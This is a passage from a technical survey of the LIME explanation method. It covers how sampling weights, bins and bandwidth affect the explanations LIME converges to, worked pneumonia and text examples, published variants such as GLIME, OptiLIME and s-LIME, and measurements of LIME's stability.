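Euclidean distance keeps growing as more patches are switched off, while cosine distance never exceeds 1. Tan and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because the 2016 paper suggests it for images, but the released software uses cosine distance by default, so they combined Euclidean distance with a bandwidth meant for cosine distance. With the software's defaults, the weights are large enough to make the penalty negligible. The choice of distance also explains why Garreau and Mardaoui's bound contains no power of 2^d, unlike the bound Tan and colleagues derive by following the same proof.

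Even with Euclidean distance, the sample weights cause more of the instability than the penalty does. When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, LIME became only slightly more stable, while giving all samples equal weight helped much more. If only a few samples have noticeable weight, they cannot determine dozens of coefficients, with or without a penalty. Telnoff and colleagues used no penalty, and their Quickshift explanations still varied widely. Garreau and von Luxburg's exception for very small bandwidths already covers this case.

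The 0.4 figure therefore should not count as a measurement of default LIME. Lindl and colleagues got 0.889 with nearly default settings, which suggests that default explanations of photographs are considerably more stable, although they used a different network and measure. Repeating the GLIME experiment with cosine distance would give a direct comparison. Anyone who prefers Euclidean distance can avoid the problem by raising the bandwidth. With 40 patches and a bandwidth of 5, a typical sample has a weight of 0.45, and Tan and colleagues found that removing the penalty or the weights then made little difference.

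### Other repairs

The easiest repair is to fix the random seed. LIME then returns the same explanation every time, but the sampling error is as large as before and the user can no longer see it. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random sampling with the statistical design of experiments, which systematically chooses the inputs to query. Zafar and Khan's DLIME avoids artificial samples and fits the surrogate model to a cluster of training data near the instance. Visani and colleagues point out that DLIME's fit may be poor where training data are sparse.

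*OptiLIME* (2020) tunes the bandwidth to make the explanation as stable as possible while keeping an acceptable fit to the black-box model. This can help a user who has no other basis for choosing a bandwidth, but it doesn't reduce the noise at a given bandwidth.

In 2024, Bora and colleagues introduced SLICE for images. It discards patches whose coefficients keep changing sign, and it blurs patches instead of filling them with their average colour. The team reported that SLICE's explanations were more consistent than LIME's.

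Bayesian versions of LIME start from a prior belief about the coefficients and update it with the samples. Ridge regression is a simple case, because its penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each coefficient is near zero. BayLIME, by Zhao and colleagues, lets the user supply a more informative prior, and they too reported better agreement between runs. Some of that agreement comes from the prior, which pulls every run towards the same values whether or not they are right. Slack and colleagues instead use a Bayesian model to measure the uncertainty of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a frequentist counterpart to that work.

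### Stable around which answer?

A repair that only adds samples, as S-LIME does, leaves the values that LIME's coefficients converge to unchanged. Changing the weights, the patches or the way of altering the input can change those values. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two patches showing a dog is visible, and 0 otherwise. With Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 0.25, nearly all the weight falls on pictures with at most one patch hidden. Hiding one dog patch doesn't change the output, so both dog patches' coefficients approach zero. With cosine distance and the same bandwidth, about half the patches are hidden in a typical sample, so each dog patch often matters because the other is hidden. Both coefficients then approach a value just under 0.5. GLIME-Binomial would quickly converge to coefficients near zero, while the standard software would eventually converge to values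 just under 0.5.

GLIME-Gauss, another of Tan and colleagues' versions, changes the question further by adding random noise to the picture instead of hiding patches. When applied to individual pixels without a penalty, this sampling gives the model's average gradient around the picture, which is what the existing method SmoothGrad computes. The result describes how sensitive the model is to small changes, which may have little to do with how it responds when a whole patch is hidden.

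Agreement between runs does not show that an explanation is faithful. Conti and colleagues note that even arbitrary scores can reach the highest possible k-stability. Conversely, when Lindl and colleagues replaced hidden patches with realistic content from an image-generating model, their explanations varied more between runs than LIME's but were better at picking out a region from which the network could still recognise the object.

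## What does LIME converge to when the model is simple?

For simple models, the explanation LIME converges to mostly makes sense. Features that the model ignores get coefficients at or near zero, and when the model is a sum of separate effects, each coefficient reflects only its own feature. The sizes of the coefficients are harder to interpret, because each one compares averages over the perturbed samples rather than measuring how the prediction would change if the instance being explained changed.

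### The limit for tabular data

The convergence proof gives the limit as β^f = Σ⁻¹Γ^f. Multiplying this out, Garreau and von Luxburg get the coefficient of feature j:

β_j^f = [p²c² E(π z_j f(x)) − pc E(π f(x))] / (c^d (pc − 1)).

Here x is a random perturbed sample with weight π and interpretable features z_j, and E is the expected value over samples. As before, p is the number of bins per feature and c is the average weight factor.

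As the bandwidth grows, all the weights approach 1, and so does c. The formula then becomes

β_j^f = p/(p − 1) · (E[f(x) | x_j in the instance's bin] − E[f(x)]).

The bracket is the model's mean output when feature j lies in the instance's bin, minus its mean output over all samples. Because the overall mean includes the samples in the instance's bin, the bracket equals (p − 1)/p times the difference between the mean output inside the bin and the mean output in the other bins. Multiplying by p/(p − 1) makes the coefficient equal to that difference.

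Suppose the pneumonia model predicts an average risk of 0.29 for samples aged 63 to 75 and 0.17 for samples of other ages. The overall mean is 0.20, and the age coefficient is 4/3 × (0.29 − 0.20) = 0.12, which equals the difference between the two averages, 0.29 − 0.17.

At smaller bandwidths, the coefficient is the difference between weighted versions of those two means. With ten features and the default bandwidth, the instance's bin gets 27% of the weight on each feature instead of 25%, so the simpler formula is a good approximation.

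### Sums of models and unused features

The limit depends on the model only through expected values, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For any two models f and g, therefore,

β^(f+g) = β^f + β^g.

Doubling a model's output doubles LIME's coefficients, and adding a constant changes only the intercept. The same holds for text and images. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this kind of linearity by adding two Gaussian kernel functions, and Mardaoui and Garreau did so by adding two random forests that take text as input. In both cases, adding the separate explanations gave the same result as explaining the combined model, apart from sampling noise.

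This makes larger models easier to analyse. A random forest averages many decision trees, and each tree is a sum of terms, one per leaf. If we know the limit for a single leaf, we can sum over the leaves and average over the trees to get the limit for the whole forest.

An additive model has the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), with a separate function for each feature. Because LIME samples the features independently, the blood pressure term has the same mean whichever bin age falls in, so it cancels when we subtract one mean from the other. What remains is

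β_j^f = (mean of f_j in the instance's bin) − (mean of f_j in the other bins).

Changing only the model's blood pressure function would not change the age coefficient. The bandwidth doesn't affect it either, because LIME gives all the other bins the same weight.

The argument for unused features is similar, but it works for any bounded model, however complicated. If the model never uses feature j, its mean output is the same inside and outside the instance's bin for that feature, so the coefficient is zero. LIME samples features independently, which can produce impossible patients but helps here. In real data, older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so a model that uses only blood pressure gives them higher risks on average. If LIME's samples kept that correlation, age could get a nonzero coefficient.

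Garreau and von Luxburg tested this by training a kernel model on wine-quality data without the last six features. LIME gave those six features coefficients that were zero apart from sampling noise. This matters for the doctor who sees "asthma: lowers risk" and wonders whether the model learned it. If the model ignored asthma, LIME should give it a coefficient near zero when run with enough samples, although the theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features.

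### Linear models

In a linear model, f_j(x_j) = λ_j x_j, where λ_j is the model's own coefficient. The additive formula then becomes β_j^f = λ_j v_j, with

v_j = 1/(p − 1) · Σ_b (μ_j* − μ_jb).

Here μ_jb is the mean of feature j over samples in bin b, μ_j* is its mean in the instance's bin, and the sum runs over all p bins. So v_j is the average difference between the mean of the instance's bin and the means of the other bins.

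Suppose the mean ages in the four bins are 35, 55, 69 and 81, and the model adds 0.01 to the predicted risk for each year of age. For a 70-year-old, v_j is 69 − (35 + 55 + 81)/3 = 12 years, so the coefficient is 0.12. For a patient over 75, it is 0.28. For someone in the youngest bin, it is correctly negative, because being young lowers the predicted risk. For a bin near the middle of the range, v_j can be zero.

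Garreau and von Luxburg count it in LIME's favour that its coefficient for each feature is proportional to the model's own coefficient, λ_j. But the multiplier, v_j, differs between features, so LIME may rank them differently from the model's coefficients. This is partly a good thing, because a ranking by λ_j alone would depend on the choice of units. If we measured age in months instead of years, λ_j would be twelve times smaller and v_j twelve times larger, so LIME's coefficient would stay the same.

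Kernel SHAP also multiplies λ_j by a difference, but the difference is between the instance's own value and the overall mean, giving λ_j(ξ_j − E[x_j]). In this example the mean age is 60, so the 70-year-old gets 0.10. LIME's factor v_j comes from the bins. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that without bins, and with independent, identically distributed normal features, LIME's coefficients converge to the λ_j.

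These results apply to models whose *output* is linear. A logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, but LIME explains its predicted probability, which is nonlinear in the inputs. The formula λ_j v_j therefore doesn't apply, though features the model doesn't use still get zero.

The simplified LIME in *Explaining the Explainer* has a different multiplier, which depends on the bandwidth. Garreau and von Luxburg tested that version on f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, using 20 runs of 10,000 samples and a bandwidth of 1. Their theory predicts limits of about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the other eight, and the runs matched these values. The signs and zeros are correct, but the first coefficient is nearly three times the size of the second even though the model's own coefficients are equal in size. They conclude that users should not overinterpret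 the values.

They also trained two models on Boston house prices with 13 features. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients clustered around the predicted limits. For a non-linear kernel model, they replaced λ_j in the formula with the model's partial derivatives at the instance, and LIME's coefficients agreed only roughly with the resulting values.

### Decision trees and Gaussian kernels

A leaf of a decision tree covers a box, such as "age over 63 and blood oxygen in the lowest quarter". The function that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside is a product of one function per feature. For any model of the form f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d), independent sampling again simplifies the limit. The coefficient of feature j is

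When the model is a product of functions that each depend on one feature, LIME's coefficient for feature j converges to the mean of f_j in the instance's bin minus its mean in the other bins, with this difference multiplied by the product of the weighted means of the other functions.

Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 0.4 for patients in that box and 0.1 for everyone else, and our 70-year-old has low blood oxygen. At a large bandwidth, the limit coefficients are as follows.

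- Blood oxygen gets 0.3 × 1/2 × (1 − 0) = 0.15. Half of the samples are over 63, and none of the other oxygen bins meets the condition.
- Age gets 0.3 × 1/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.05. A quarter of the samples have low oxygen, and one of the three other age bins is also over 63.
- The other eight features get zero.

LIME finds the two features that the tree uses and gets both signs right. But the oxygen coefficient is three times as large as the other, even though failing either condition would lower this patient's predicted risk by the same 0.3. The coefficients differ because changing the oxygen bin changes the prediction more on average over all the samples.

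Garreau and von Luxburg checked the general formula on trees of depth 3 trained to predict either the sum of the features or the sum of their squares. The coefficients from 100 runs matched the theory for both. The same formula applies to a Gaussian kernel function, a smooth bump, because it is also a product of one function per feature. They checked the limit on this function too.

### Text

The limit for text has to allow for correlated features. On average a perturbed document keeps about half of its distinct words, but one that keeps the word "food" also keeps about two thirds of the others. If LIME simply compared documents with and without "food", it would give "food" credit for the other words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write the limit for a large bandwidth and a long document as

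β_j ≈ 3 · (m_j − average of m_k over all words k),

where m_j is the model's mean output over documents that keep word j. So LIME compares documents that keep "food" with documents that keep some other word.

The factor of 3 puts the result on the right scale. If a model outputs 1 whenever "food" is present and 0 otherwise, m_j is 1 for "food" and about 2/3 for every other word, so "food" gets a coefficient of 3 × 1/3 = 1. Mardaoui and Garreau's exact formula gives 1 for "food" and 0 for every other word, at any bandwidth.

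Their decision tree outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With z₁, z₂ and z₃ marking the presence of those words, the tree is

z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃.

The explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations of its terms, so we only need the limit for each product. At a large bandwidth, each word in a product of two gets about 0.5, each word in a product of three gets about 0.3, and words outside the product get almost 0. So "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. The default bandwidth gives more weight to documents with few deletions, which lowers the value for "food" to about 0.6.

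LIME identifies the right three words and gives the most weight to the one at the root of the tree. But if a review contains all three, deleting "food" alone does not change the output, because the other two words are enough. Its coefficient of 0.6 comes from the many perturbed documents in which "about" or "everything" is also missing.

For linear models, Mardaoui and Garreau assume that the model receives TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. The values are then rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. If the model multiplies word j's value φ_j by λ_j and adds up the results, the limit is

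β_j ≈ 1.36 · λ_j · φ_j.

A word with λ_j = 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 gets a coefficient of about 0.82, although it contributes 0.6 to the model's output.

The factor of 1.36 comes from the rescaling. When LIME deletes words, the values of the remaining words rise so that their squares still add up to 1. Documents that keep word j are missing about a third of the rest on average, which raises the word's value by a factor of 1/√(2/3), or 1.22. Documents that keep word j and one other given word are missing about a quarter, so the factor is 1.15. Putting both into the limit formula gives 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

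The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the signs or the ranking. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth and a document with many words, none of which dominates, but the formula also matched LIME's output at the default bandwidth. Words with λ_j = 0 get coefficients near zero but not exactly zero, because deleting such a word raises the other words' values and so slightly changes the model's output.

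Lopardo and colleagues moved beyond linear models and trees to derive an approximate limit for a neural network with a single attention layer. Language models use attention to weigh the words of a text against each other.

### Images

For images, each patch is equally likely to be on or off, as if a table had two bins per feature. At a large bandwidth the limit is the tabular formula with p = 2:

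β_j^f = 2 · (E[f(x) | patch j on] − E[f(x)]).

This equals the mean output with patch j on minus the mean output with it off. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reaches the same result through game theory. With equal weights and no penalty, LIME's coefficients are Banzhaf values, which average a player's contribution equally over all coalitions of the other players. Shapley values use the same contributions but weight the coalitions by size.

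Garreau and Mardaoui applied their limit to a shape detector for greyscale images. The detector outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed set (the shape) is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape, the shape overlaps p patches (here p no longer counts bins), and LIME fills hidden patches with black. Then the detector outputs 1 only if all p patches are visible.

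If one of these patches is on, the other p − 1 are all on with probability 1/2^(p−1), so the mean output is 1/2^(p−1). If it is off, the output is always 0. Each patch that contains part of the shape therefore gets

β_j^f ≈ 1/2^(p−1).

For any other patch, the mean output is 1/2^p whether the patch is on or off, so its coefficient is about zero. At the default bandwidth, the coefficients are slightly higher. For example, if the image has 60 patches and the shape is split over two of them, each of those two gets a coefficient of about 0.51 instead of 0.50.

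LIME gives the patches equal coefficients, which Garreau and Mardaoui describe as dividing the importance evenly, but the total is not constant. One patch gets 1, two get 0.5 each, and three get 0.25 each, for a total of 0.75. Shapley values would give three patches a third each. A shape that barely crosses into a second patch counts as split, so a single pixel there is enough to halve the first patch's coefficient.

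If the model is linear in the pixels, with coefficient λ_u for pixel u, the limit is

β_j^f = Σ_{u in patch j} λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u),

where ξ_u is the pixel's value in the image and ξ̄_u is the value LIME substitutes when it hides the patch. This is how much the model's output rises when patch j is switched on, regardless of which other patches are on. The surrogate model can therefore reproduce the black-box model exactly, which is why the formula holds at any bandwidth. The intercept and coefficients add up to the model's output for the original image.

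Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on a handwritten digit, using a model whose coefficients rose towards the lower right corner. One patch in that corner was entirely black, so replacing it with black changed nothing, and LIME correctly gave it a weight of zero.

### The link to integrated gradients

In a linear model, the partial derivative with respect to pixel u is λ_u everywhere, so its average along the path that integrated gradients uses is also λ_u. If the baseline is the image with every patch hidden, the pixel's integrated gradients score is therefore λ_u(ξ_u − ξ̄_u). Summing these scores over a patch gives exactly LIME's limit coefficient, so the two methods agree for linear models.

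No such proof exists for neural networks. Garreau and Mardaoui reasoned that a smooth network might be close enough to linear between the hidden image and the original for the two methods to give similar results. They averaged the gradients along the path between the two images because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero when a network is very confident. They compared the five patches with the largest positive coefficients under each method, using 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet challenge.

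| Network | Images | Layers | Jaccard index, top five patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 |

Choosing five of the 60 patches at random would score about 0.05, so even the lowest figure shows a real connection. But at 0.35 the two lists typically share only two or three of their five patches, and the coefficients differed considerably. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's sampling noise. The near-perfect agreement in the first row comes from a network that classified only 35% of images correctly, so it is weak evidence about networks people would use.

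Where the link holds, integrated gradients approximates LIME with 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 queries. The approximation fails completely for random forests. A forest's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients gives every patch a score of zero. LIME still detects the jumps because it compares the outputs directly.

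## When is the limit itself misleading?

Adding samples removes LIME's random error, but the limit explanation can still mislead. It can give a zero coefficient to a feature that the model relies on, or a large one to a feature that makes no difference near the instance. The signs of its coefficients can also depend on the bandwidth, which nobody has a reliable way to choose. Repeating LIME would not reveal these problems, because every run would give the same explanation.

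### How the choice of bins can erase a feature

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for feature j converges to λ_j v_j, where λ_j is the model's coefficient and v_j is the gap between the mean of the instance's bin and the average of the other bins' means. If v_j is zero, LIME's coefficient converges to zero, however large λ_j is.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate this with training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. Suppose that the instance has the value 1 for some feature and that λ_j = 6. With LIME's default of four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The instance falls in the third bin, so

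v_j = 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 = 10/3,

and LIME's coefficient is 20. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The instance now falls in the central bin, so

v_j = 0 − (−8 − 4 + 4 + 8)/4 = 0.

The coefficient drops from 20 to 0, although the model and the instance are unchanged. In an experiment with ten features, switching from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero in 100 runs of 5,000 samples.

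The default of four bins can also be misleading. Suppose a linear model uses income, and the mean incomes in the four bins are $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000. The means of the other three bins average $40,000, the same as the third bin's mean, so LIME gives everyone in the third bin a coefficient of zero for income.

One can defend the zero in a narrow sense, because the model's average output in the central bin is the same as in the other bins. Kernel SHAP also gives zero to a feature of a linear model, but only when the feature's value equals its mean. LIME gives zero throughout the bin from −2 to 2, even though this model's output rises by 24 across it. The user also can't distinguish this zero from that of a feature the model ignores. Running LIME again with a different number of bins can help, because a feature the model uses will usually get a nonzero value, while an ignored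 one will stay at zero.

### How the bandwidth can erase a feature

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the choice of bandwidth can also make their simplified LIME miss a feature the model uses. When they lowered the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's coefficient for the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ went from about −4.1 to zero. The first feature's coefficient stayed nonzero, so the bandwidth was not simply too small for the method to work.

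This version of LIME weights samples by their actual distance from the instance, so changing the bandwidth moves the weighted mean of the samples. At a small bandwidth, the weighted mean is close to the instance, and as the bandwidth grows it moves towards the mean of the data. If it passes the midpoint of the instance's bin on the way, there is a bandwidth at which the samples inside and outside the bin have the same weighted mean. The coefficient is then zero. Their condition for this amounts to

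ν² = σ² (ξ_j − m_j)/(m_j − μ_j),

where m_j is the midpoint of the bin, and μ_j and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampling distribution. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the bin just above the mean runs from 0 to 0.67. An instance at 0.5 loses its coefficient when the bandwidth is about 0.69. At smaller bandwidths, the coefficient has the opposite sign to the model's own.

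LIME's default weights do not cause this problem for linear models, because the bandwidth drops out of v_j whatever the bin means are. The weights are therefore the more likely cause of the difference from Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier version, though they suspect it arises mainly because that version used the same normal distribution for every bin.

### Why a sign can change with the bandwidth

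For nonlinear models, the bandwidth matters under the default weights and can even reverse the sign of a coefficient. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a kernel model trained on the Wine data, the third feature's coefficient was negative at some bandwidths and positive at others. In a text that Mardaoui and Garreau studied, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default of 0.25 is not far from where the sign changes.

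Interactions between features can produce such reversals. Suppose that in the pneumonia model, being in our patient's age bin raises the predicted risk by 0.2 if blood oxygen is also in the patient's bin, but lowers it by 0.1 otherwise. Let a be the share of the total weight that falls on samples in the patient's oxygen bin. The age coefficient then converges to

0.2a − 0.1(1 − a).

A smaller bandwidth increases a.

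| Bandwidth | a | Age coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.113 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| 2.37 (default for ten features) | 0.27 | −0.020 |
| Very large | 0.25 | −0.025 |

For this patient, moving to another age bin would lower the predicted risk by 0.2, yet the default explanation lists the patient's age as lowering the risk. That is true on average over LIME's samples, but not for this patient, whose prediction the user wanted to understand.

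Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths and consider the default satisfactory. Large bandwidths avoid the range where coefficients shrink and signs seem to change, but they also make the explanation less local. In the example above, a larger bandwidth only makes the wrong sign more stable. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), which proposes a rival method, includes a simulation that supports the opposite advice. LIME recovered the conditional structure built into the simulated data more clearly at smaller bandwidths.

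Coefficients in the limit explanation do not always go to zero as the bandwidth does. Garreau and von Luxburg state that they all do, which is one of the arguments for large bandwidths, but their own formula for linear models, λ_j v_j, does not contain the bandwidth. Coefficients do vanish in their experiments, but those use LIME's default ridge penalty, which dominates the fit once the sample weights are tiny.

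### Attempts to choose the bandwidth

The theorems give the limit explanation for any bandwidth, but they don't provide a way to choose the bandwidth. LIME averages the model's behaviour over a different mix of samples at each bandwidth, and the limit is the correct result for that mix. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg say that finding a well-founded rule for choosing the bandwidth is still an open problem.

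*Green LIME* points out that a highly nonlinear model calls for a small bandwidth, but a user who doesn't know the model's shape can't tell what bandwidth would be reasonable. Zhao and colleagues say in *BayLIME* (2020) that the best available strategy is to try several settings and see whether the explanations make sense, though they admit that this invites error and bias. This could be especially harmful in the asthma and pneumonia case, where a doctor might keep adjusting the bandwidth until a correct but surprising explanation disappeared.

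*OptiLIME* automates the choice of bandwidth. The user sets a target for R², the share of the variation in the black-box model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and the program searches for the largest bandwidth that meets it, on the reasoning that a larger bandwidth makes the explanation more stable but the fit worse. Visani and colleagues tried this on a toy problem with one feature and on a model of 20-year mortality trained on health data from 14,407 people. They explained the predictions for two of those people with a target of 0.9, and each search took two to two and a half minutes. The search selected a smaller bandwidth for one person than for the other, and the explanation with the smaller bandwidth was less stable.

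A target fit is easier to understand than a bandwidth, but the user still has to choose the target. The test also had no correct explanation to compare against, so it shows only that the search can find a bandwidth with the requested fit, not that the coefficients are right.

In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found that a smaller bandwidth does not always improve the fit. (Their method is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME.) They turned off LIME's binning and explained a random forest trained on the Wine data. At a bandwidth of 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the instance being explained, and every coefficient was zero. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. The ridge penalty, which Visani and colleagues argue for removing in *OptiLIME*, may account for part of the disagreement between the two papers.

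Gaudel and colleagues propose a remedy, s-LIME, which, like GLIME, uses the bandwidth to control the sampling instead of the weights. For tabular data, s-LIME adds random noise to the instance, and for images it partly fades patches towards black. As the bandwidth shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient instead of going to zero.

s-LIME and LIME were compared at the bandwidths that gave each its best average R². s-LIME found all of the features used by a logistic regression trained on the Compas data about criminal defendants, while LIME found 52%. For a decision tree trained on the same data, s-LIME found 66% and LIME found 65%. A very local explanation of a tree is empty, because a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. s-LIME also cannot handle text, because it needs a model that accepts continuous inputs.

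s-LIME's surrogates also fitted neural networks better. For a ResNet that classified time series of starlight, the average R² was 0.87, against 0.44 for LIME. This is weaker evidence than the recall scores, because each surrogate's fit depends on its own set of samples, and any smooth model looks nearly linear in a small enough neighbourhood.

They also found that the settings with the highest R² tended to recover the most correct features, which is more useful for choosing a bandwidth. They could check this only on models simple enough that the correct features were known. For three instances explained with s-LIME on the ResNet, the best bandwidths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so a single default is unlikely to suit every prediction of a complex model.

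Knab and colleagues list other variants that adjust the weighting, including Kernel-LIME and US-LIME. They found no public code for half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many of the papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME, so there is little basis for saying which way of setting the bandwidth works best. A user can at least run LIME at several bandwidths and distrust any coefficient that changes sign between them.

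### Credit for a distant bump

LIME's default weights ignore how far a sample has moved outside the instance's bins, so the model's behaviour far from the instance can produce a large coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg call these coefficients artefacts. They occur when a distant bump in the model's output lines up with the instance along one axis.

Suppose a model has two features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10, and outputs 1 if both are above 5 and 0 otherwise. With four bins per feature and the default bandwidth of 1.06, the limit coefficients are as follows.

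| Instance (x₁, x₂) | Model's output | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7), inside the bump | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| (7, −8), aligned with it on x₁ | 0 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| (−8, −8), aligned on neither | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The model's output is constant over a wide region around (7, −8). Changing x₁ alone would never alter the output, because x₂ is too low. Yet LIME assigns x₁ a coefficient of 0.22, twice the size of the one for x₂, the feature that keeps the output at 0. This happens because samples with x₁ above 5 sometimes also have x₂ above 5, and those samples still carry considerable weight.

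Garreau and von Luxburg trained a two-dimensional regression tree on a bump and explained three points, one near the bump and two far away but aligned with it. The first feature's coefficient stayed high for all three. They saw the same pattern with a Gaussian kernel function, even with ten bins per feature. Explanations for this function were close to zero away from the bump, as one would want, except where the instance shared a bin with the bump's centre along one of the axes.

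They add that these artefacts should be less visible in high dimensions, where such alignments are less common. They also expect that local variation will matter more than distant bumps when the model is complicated. The first point holds for a bump that is narrow on every feature. With ten features and default settings, an instance that is aligned with such a bump on only one feature gets a coefficient of about three millionths of the bump's height. (Even an instance inside the bump gets only about seven millionths.)

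But a shallow tree can have hundreds of features available and use only two of them in a given leaf. The earlier pneumonia tree uses only two of its ten features, age and blood oxygen, and predicts a higher risk only for patients over 63 with low oxygen. A 70-year-old whose oxygen is in the highest quarter would get a prediction of 0.1 at any age, but LIME gives age a coefficient of about 0.05. That is nearly the same as for a 70-year-old with low oxygen, whose age does affect the prediction. The eight unused features make the artefact slightly worse, because the default bandwidth grows with the number of features and so gives distant samples more weight.

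Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that weights based on more than the 0/1 features might help. Using the actual distance would give remote samples less weight, but their simplified LIME already used it, and that was the version in which changing the bandwidth could remove a feature from the explanation.

### The surrogate's error at the instance

Even with unlimited samples, LIME's surrogate model can disagree with the black-box model at the instance being explained. The surrogate's prediction there is the sum of the intercept and all the coefficients, and LIME does not require this sum to equal the black-box model's output.

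One reason the limit can be misleading is that the surrogate's only input is which bins the instance falls in. Suppose a model uses age alone and predicts a risk of 0.01 per year of age. In the bin from 63 to 75, where the mean age is 69, the surrogate predicts 0.69 for everyone, while the model predicts 0.64 for a 64-year-old and 0.74 for a 74-year-old. Shapley values avoid this mismatch because they are defined to add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline.

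The other reason is that a linear surrogate cannot represent interactions. For the 70-year-old with low oxygen, the pneumonia tree predicts 0.4. At a large bandwidth, the surrogate has an intercept of 0.0875 and coefficients of 0.15 for oxygen and 0.05 for age, so it predicts 0.29. Here the tree's output is constant within each bin, so the whole error comes from the interaction.

Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for the error of their simplified LIME at the instance being explained when the model is linear, and showed that this error is generally not zero. They ran LIME 100 times on 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the errors clustered around the predicted value. They note that LIME is meant to make a model interpretable rather than to copy it accurately, but they think a large error may hint that the explanation is unreliable.

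If the exact value of a feature matters, they recommend using more bins or none at all. Narrower bins reduce the first kind of error, but they leave fewer samples in the instance's bin, which makes the coefficients noisier. Narrower bins would not help with the pneumonia tree, because its error does not come from variation inside a bin.

A small error alone doesn't show that an explanation is reliable either. In the example with five bins and λ_j = 6, if the model is just 6x_j, the model and the surrogate both predict 0 for an instance at exactly 0. The error is therefore zero, but LIME's coefficient for x_j, the only feature the model uses, is also 0.

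## Do similar inputs and similar models get similar explanations?

With enough samples, LIME gives nearly equal explanations for two models whose outputs are nearly equal. But two nearly identical patients can get different explanations if a bin boundary separates them, and their age coefficients can even have opposite signs. Versions of LIME without bins avoid these jumps, but smoother explanations are not always better, because some models' outputs do change abruptly.

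### Early measurements of input stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation should stay roughly constant around the input it explains. To test this, they adapted the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If e(x) is the explanation of input x, the score of an instance ξ is

L(ξ) = max ‖e(ξ) − e(x)‖ / ‖ξ − x‖,

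where the maximum runs over all inputs x within a small distance ε of ξ. A score of 5 means that some neighbour's explanation differs from the instance's by five times the distance between the two inputs. No particular score is ideal, so they used it only to compare methods.

They looked for the worst neighbour with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next input to try. With ε = 0.1, they allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For the Compas data, whose features are categorical, they compared only real defendants from a test set of about 600.

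On a toy problem, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but not of a small neural network. With a random forest on the Boston housing data, both methods gave considerably different explanations for almost identical rows. In a comparison of seven methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits, slight noise barely changed the predicted probability but changed all the explanations, LIME's most of all. The researchers concluded that methods based on perturbed samples are less stable than gradient methods.

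These scores reflect sampling noise and the model's own behavior as well as input instability. In the earlier estimate for the pneumonia model, a run's coefficient vector was typically off by about 0.03, so two runs on the *same* patient would differ by about 0.04. If two inputs are 0.01 apart, that noise alone produces a score of 4, and a search for the maximum tends to find such cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report how much LIME varied when the input stayed the same. A random forest's output also changes in jumps, so some of the changes in its explanations may have been correct.

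### Why tabular LIME jumps

For tabular data, the explanation LIME converges to as the number of samples grows depends on the instance only through the bins its feature values fall into. All instances in the same combination of bins therefore have the same limit explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a kernel model trained on the Wine data. When they moved the instance within its bins, the explanations differed only by sampling noise.

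However, the explanation can change abruptly at a bin boundary, even if the model is linear. In the earlier example, the model adds 0.01 to the predicted risk for each year of age, and LIME's limit coefficients are as follows.

| Patient's age | Mean age in the bin | LIME's age coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Under 48 | 35 | −0.33 |
| 48 to 63 | 55 | −0.07 |
| 63 to 75 | 69 | 0.12 |
| Over 75 | 81 | 0.28 |

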